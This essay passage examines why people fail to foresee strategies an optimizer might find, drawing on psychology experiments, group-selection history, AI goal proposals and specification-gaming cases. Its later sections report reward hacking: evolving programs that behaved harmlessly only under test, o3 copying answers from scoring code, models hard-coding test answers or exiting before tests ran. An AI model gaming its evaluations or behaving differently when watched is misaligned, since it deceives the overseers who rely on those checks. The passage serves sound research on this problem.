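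Morris and colleagues also tested how well people search for what they least want, which bears on the chess objection. They asked 387 people to name the meal they would most, or least, want somebody to cook for them. Those looking for the worst meal were over six times as likely to think of a food they liked as those looking for the best meal were to think of one they disliked. So reversing a preference takes some effort even when the instruction is explicit. Part of the difference may be because there are more likeable meals than nasty ones. A version that asked about months, with as many good ones as bad, found a difference in the same direction, but the researchers call it preliminary because only one of its two rounds of data gave a significant result. In both versions, people were as good at picking the worst of the options they had thought of as at picking the best. The meal instruction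 also asked for "normal meals", which excluded anything weird.

Searching like this usually makes sense. Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out how well an action suited the situation took 1 unit, and performing an action took 25. An agent that checked every action could find the best one but had time to perform it only once, while an agent that followed habit could act 41 times, though often badly. Unless past value predicted present value perfectly, the most successful agents checked between 2 and 12 of the actions with the highest past value. Human participants typically reported considering two to four actions.

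The simulated correlations between past and present value were all positive, with a minimum of 0.25. For a weird alternative the correlation is likely to be negative, so a shortlist of personal favourites is unlikely to include it. An AI that can check options with little computation doesn't need such a short list.

The food and month results all rely on people's memory of what they considered. The researchers chose this method to avoid interrupting the decision, but people may forget an idea they dismissed in half a second.

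### Settling on the first answer

People can also miss a better option that is neither unpleasant nor weird. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) examines this effect, called Einstellung (German for "set"), in chess. The researchers gave strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate and told them to find the quickest. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every good player knows, and the other took three moves. Scientific American reports that once players had recognized the smothered mate, they seemed unable to notice the shorter solution. They did find it when the researchers moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, so lack of skill cannot explain why they had missed it.

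These players knew that they needed the best solution and believed that they were looking for it, so they had not confused helping with maximizing. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) tracked their eye movements and found that they kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered to the idea they already had (*The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*). An observer without an eye tracker might easily conclude that such players had stopped searching. Yudkowsky's impression that proposers "failed to search at all" could be wrong even if he has described their behaviour accurately, because they may have searched while their attention stayed on people being happy.

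Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* describes a follow-up by Heather Sheridan and Eyal Reingold with 17 expert and 17 novice players. When the familiar manoeuvre was good but second best, both groups rarely looked at the squares that would have revealed the better move. When the familiar manoeuvre was an obvious blunder, all the experts and most of the novices found the alternative. The smile proposal resembles the first case because making people happy does work, so the proposer has no reason to look for another way.

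Chess should make the alternative easier to find, since the rules define success exactly and the players see every piece. Fixation occurs even there, so it is a plausible cause of people's failure to foresee an AI's strategies. But players would have welcomed the checkmate they missed as much as the one they found, so the experiments cannot show whether fixation adds to the effect of distaste or explains some of what looks like distaste.

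### Bringing missing options to mind

Several of these results suggest ways to reduce the oversight, although the researchers did not test them on AI goals. Extra time helped people recognize that immoral acts were possible. Asking for more answers also seems to help, because the immoral ways to get $1,000 appeared late. Suppose that each idea is independent and has a one in twenty chance of being unpleasant. Someone who has four ideas will miss the unpleasant kind about 81% of the time, compared with about 8% for someone who has fifty. Having more ideas might be enough for people to think of heroin. It would help much less with molecular smiley faces if, as the multiplication formula implies, an option that is both bad and unheard of is far less likely to come to mind.

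Changing the question may work better than asking for more answers. *The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"* (Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz, 2025) reports a study of adults and children who had learned about amounts with a true average of 40. High amounts were best for some participants and low amounts for others. The researchers asked for either the first amount that came to mind or a random sample. The average answers, from the study's supplementary tables, were as follows.

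| Age | First to mind, high best | First to mind, low best | Random sample, high best | Random sample, low best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 68 | 23 | 65 | 45 |
| 6–7 | 76 | 29 | 61 | 34 |
| 8–9 | 58 | 14 | 66 | 33 |
| Adult | 73 | 22 | 44 | 38 |

For adults, the gap between the two versions shrank from 51 to 6 when the question asked for a random sample. Adults can apparently set goodness aside when asked to, at least for a single number. The children's gaps shrank less, which suggests that the ability develops with age. The adults' result favours Yudkowsky's idea that people neglect a step they are able to take. The worst-meal experiment points more towards a limit on what people can do, because they kept thinking of foods they liked despite a clear instruction. However, a random sample only requires people to ignore what is good, while finding the worst meal requires them to search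 for what is bad. Predicting an optimizer for U requires them to rank options by a standard that may have nothing to do with either.

*Option generation in decision making*, which reviews earlier findings and presents a new study, reports that people differ enormously in how many options they produce, and that expertise in the subject made no significant difference in most investigations. Ideation fluency was a better predictor for complex problems. Psychologists measure it by asking people to list as many uses as they can for an everyday object. Such tests count ideas, however, and someone could list many pleasant ways to make people smile without thinking of the unpleasant one an optimizer might choose.

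The chess experiments suggest removing the first idea, as the researchers did by moving the bishop. For the smile proposal, this would mean asking how an AI could get the most smiles if it could not make anyone happy. The expected option can then no longer hold the proposer's attention, and paralysing people's facial muscles becomes a much more obvious answer.

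## Recorded cases of experts and designers being surprised

The people in these experiments planned dinners and played chess. Biologists, AI researchers and programmers have forecast what natural selection or a learning program would produce, which is closer to the kind of forecast Yudkowsky has in mind, and some of them were wrong. A wrong forecast counts as missing the weird alternative only if the forecaster never thought of the winning strategy. Someone who thought of it but expected it to score badly, or who tried to block it and failed, made a different mistake.

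### Restrained predators and cannibal beetles

Yudkowsky tells the biologists' story at greatest length in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, on Read the Sequences. Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton were among those who believed that predators would restrain their breeding. According to Sinervo's *Levels of Selection* (1997), Wynne-Edwards reasoned that a group that strips its food supply dies out while a group whose members limit their breeding survives, so restraint should spread as the greedy groups disappear. G. C. Williams and other critics replied that an individual that cheats in a restrained group leaves more offspring than its neighbours. Because individuals reproduce much faster than groups die out, the cheats would take over before restraint could spread.

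Yudkowsky gives the condition for restraint to spread as

C/B < F_ST,

where C is what restraint costs the individual, B is what its neighbours gain, and F_ST is the average relatedness between neighbours. If restraint costs 3% of an individual's fitness and adds 10% to its neighbours', relatedness must be above 0.3. Half-siblings have a relatedness of only 0.25, and most foxes in a district are less closely related than that.

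The strategy that beats restraint in this argument is having more cubs, which every biologist already knew about. Wynne-Edwards misjudged how well two familiar strategies would do because he overestimated how strongly competition between groups would favour restraint. Only the cannibalism could be a strategy that biologists failed to imagine, and Yudkowsky's evidence for that is an experiment that Michael Wade published in 1976.

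Wade kept flour beetles in many separate groups, each founded by 16 adults. Every 37 days he counted the adults in each group. In one set he bred the next generation from the largest groups, in another from the smallest, and in a control set he did not select between groups. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the groups he bred for large size averaged 178 adults and those he bred for small size averaged 20.

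According to Yudkowsky, the adults in the small groups had adapted to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", and he calls this result massively obvious in retrospect. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith checked Wade's paper and did not find this result. In Wade's table of averages, adults in the small groups ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than adults in the control groups. Carlsmith also found nothing about female larvae, though he acknowledges that Yudkowsky may have had another paper in mind.

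Wade was puzzled that the small groups had far fewer adults than the controls, even though on average they did at least as well on every trait he expected to affect population size. When he looked at the groups one by one, he found that they differed significantly on five of the nine traits he had measured. Some had more cannibalism than the controls, while others laid fewer eggs or took longer to develop. Wade concluded that there are many ways to end up with a small population.

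Goldsby and colleagues write that cannibalism was higher when experimenters selected for small groups. This is true of some of Wade's groups but doesn't fit the averages that Carlsmith read. Yudkowsky's version, in which the beetles simply turned to cannibalism, therefore needs correcting. Some groups evolved lower fertility, which is fairly close to the restraint that the older biologists had hoped for. Slow development may be the oddest way to a smaller count. Wade counted adults on day 37, so a beetle that was still a larva that day would have made its group look smaller even if no beetles had died or bred less.

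The corrected result still supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. Selection for small groups favoured whatever made them small, and a forecaster who expected only restraint would have missed most of what happened. But Wynne-Edwards made no forecast about Wade's beetles. He was writing about wild groups that survive famine, and we can't tell from Wade's result whether Wynne-Edwards ever considered cannibalism and dismissed it.

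Supporters of group selection instead take the experiment to show that selection between groups works. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, lists a dozen laboratory studies or pairs of studies, on beetles, plants, rats, chickens and microbes. Every one found a significant response, and the responses were always larger than classical models would suggest. One likely reason is that early models mixed the survivors of different groups together in each generation, whereas Wade kept them apart, so differences between groups could build up. The models also tended to treat each gene's effect as separate, and left out interactions between individuals. So some of the sceptics were also surprised by something their simplified models had left out, though it was neither unpleasant nor especially weird. Goodnight nevertheless calls Wynne-Edwards's explanation of population size a dismal failure,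 so the experiments do not support the prediction that predators would evolve restraint.

A later experiment on hens is a cleaner example of a bad strategy scoring well. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes how William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, tried two ways to raise egg production. In one, he bred from the best layer in each cage. Production fell because the best layers were often the hens that bullied their cagemates, and after six generations the birds were plucking and killing each other. In the other, he bred from every hen in the best cages, and production rose by 160%.

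In the report's terms, U was a hen's own egg count compared with her cagemates', and V was the total number of eggs. The expected option was to lay more, and the weird alternative was to stop the others from laying. Most people would probably miss this alternative, since counting eggs seems such a direct way to measure egg-laying. Muir may have foreseen it, since his running the two methods side by side suggests he already suspected the difference would matter.

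### Proposals for what an AI should want

Two published proposals by AI researchers are closer to the smile example, because each names a goal and the good behaviour it should produce. Arbital reports that Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, presented one at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He argued that the best and most moral goal for an AI would be progress in compressing its sensory data, that is, in describing the data in fewer bits. A good scientific theory compresses data by replacing a long list of observations with a short rule. Schmidhuber expected an AI with this goal to do science and make art.

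Yudkowsky gave his counterexample, an encrypting device, in the questions after the talk. The device could encrypt a million ones with a secret 256-bit key, so that the AI sees what looks like noise and cannot compress it. When the device then reveals the key, the AI can describe the whole stream with the key and a short decoding program. It gains nearly a million bits of compression in a moment, faster than any physicist makes progress, and it can start again with a new key. The device has to generate the key itself, because an AI that already knew the key would have nothing to discover.

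Arbital suggests that Schmidhuber did not think of this because it was weird and appealed to him less than art and science. The examples in his talk fit that explanation, but a speaker recommending a goal will choose attractive examples even if he has thought of others. Arbital gives only Yudkowsky's side of the exchange and includes no answer from Schmidhuber. The counterexample is a strong objection to the goal as Arbital states it, but weaker evidence about what Schmidhuber had considered.

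Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal is better documented, and Yudkowsky reproduces much of the record in *Magical Categories*. Hibbard wanted to build the AI in two stages. Simple machines would first learn to recognize human happiness and unhappiness. Engineers would then permanently build what those machines had learned into more capable ones as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would penalize them. Because the machines would use voices and body language as well as faces, an AI that makes tiny smiley faces is a simplified example of what could go wrong.

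Hibbard answered that a capable recognizer would not make so crude a mistake, which treats the distinction between a face and a tiny picture of one as trivial. Yudkowsky replied that telling two images apart is trivial, but deciding which of them belongs with the training examples is not. Suppose the examples are three smiles labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. One rule that fits all the labels counts a molecular smiley face as a smile, and another that fits them equally well does not. Which rule the machine learns therefore depends on how it generalizes.

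A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for sorting them into two classes. Any realistic set of examples fits an enormous number of these rules. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger of learning the wrong one with a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network passed its tests on photographs it had never seen, then failed when the Pentagon tried it, because all the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

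Learning systems do not choose among possible rules at random, so counting the rules proves less than it seems to. In the same essay, Yudkowsky mocked the idea of making a chess program by showing won and lost games to a neural network. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess in a broadly similar way, from the results of games against itself, although it also searched ahead when choosing moves. Neural networks turned out to learn categories from examples much better than the essay suggested, which makes Hibbard's confidence about ordinary faces look more reasonable than it did in 2008.

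Yudkowsky also argued that even a perfect smile recognizer would not be enough. Once powerful, an AI that had learned exactly which human expressions Hibbard would call smiles could still wire someone's face into a permanent smile and make copies. By Yudkowsky's account, Hibbard revised the plan in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, since hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

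Yudkowsky attributes anthropomorphic optimism to Hibbard, but Hibbard was replying to an alternative that Yudkowsky had already named. We don't know whether Hibbard had thought of anything similar when he wrote the 2001 paper.

### Programs that found another way

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. One comes from Charles Ofria, who works with Avida, a system that Goldsby and colleagues also used. Avida's organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space. Avida runs a program faster if it performs certain logical tasks, so that program also copies itself faster.

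To study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, Ofria needed to stop the organisms from getting faster at copying themselves. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, he deleted it. Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise.

The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop copying themselves, so they looked harmless in the test and sped up once back in the population. Ofria changed the test to use random inputs, like those in the ordinary environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the task afterward. Ofria finally solved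 the problem by tracking speeds along each family line in the main population and removing any organism that became faster than its ancestors.

This case is good evidence for the oversight. Ofria had a clear expectation, the result confused him, and his first repair left open a closely related strategy, as we would expect from the argument about nearest unblocked strategies. Distaste probably doesn't explain the oversight, because few people would be repelled by a program that stops copying itself. He more likely missed the option because it was unfamiliar, or because he thought of the test as a measuring instrument and not as part of the organisms' environment.

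Timing also mattered in Goldsby and colleagues' Avida experiments, where groups of digital organisms competed every 100 updates (Avida's unit of time) on how many kinds of task their members performed. The organisms evolved to time their tasks to suit the schedule, and did worse when the researchers moved them to a much longer or shorter one. Goldsby and colleagues had checked for this and do not describe it as a surprise, so when a program adapts to its test, that does not by itself prove that the designer failed to foresee the adaptation.

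DeepMind's *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses similar cases in machine learning. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. Stacking would earn the reward by raising that face to the height of the blue block. Instead, the arm flipped the red block over, which put its bottom face on top at the same height and was easier than stacking.

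Anyone can imagine an upside-down block, so this option was neither beyond human understanding nor unpleasant. The designers presumably pictured the block the right way up because that is how it looks in a stack. In another case, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats. Its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players. The researchers wrote afterwards that they had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, which is direct evidence that designers can fail to foresee such strategies.

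### Reward hacking in language models

By 2025 reward hacking was a familiar problem, and developers were looking for it. The evaluator METR found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 did it in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at one set of mainly software tasks, and in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a smaller set of AI research tasks. In one task, which asked for a faster program, o3 found the correct answer already computed by the scoring code and returned it. METR suggested that hacking was more common on the research tasks partly because the model could see how they were scored.

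These rates measure how often a model exploited its test, which the test's designer may have known could happen, since exploits are harder to prevent than to imagine. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude 4 that, on average, Claude Opus 4 hard-coded answers to pass tests 67% less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 69% less often. Its researchers had evidently identified this behavior and were working to remove it, but had not removed it completely.

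Researchers who knew that models can cheat have still missed particular hacks. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was being trained to write code that passed a set of tests. It learned to make the program exit before the tests had run, which the system counted as success. The researchers discovered this with the help of a second model that read the first one's written reasoning. They had apparently not foreseen this hack when they built the environment. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests is weaker evidence. The testers had asked for break-ins, so they had already imagined them, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

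### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, so their collection doesn't show how often designers are surprised. A designer who notices that a robot arm could flip the block will change the reward before training starts, and nobody writes an anecdote about it. A hundred recorded surprises could have come from 200 reward functions, in which case designers missed something in half of them, or from 100,000, in which case they missed something in one in a thousand.

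The true number of oversights is probably higher than the recorded number, because researchers often treat an odd result as a bug, fix it and publish only the version that worked. Some unforeseen strategies also go unnoticed, as the early exit might have if nobody had read the model's reasoning. The number of correct forecasts is almost entirely unknown.

METR's percentages have a proper denominator, the number of attempts by a model, but they don't measure how often designers overlook a possible hack. A single oversight in a scoring program can lead to a hack in every attempt at that task, and the model would hack just as often if the designer had foreseen the hack and left it possible. To calculate a rate of oversight, one would have to know what each designer had thought of beforehand.

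Stories may also become neater as people repeat them. Wade found several routes to a small population, but the version that circulated among people interested in AI included only the horrible one. Yudkowsky had seen several versions of the tank story but never found an original source, and he told his readers it might not be true.
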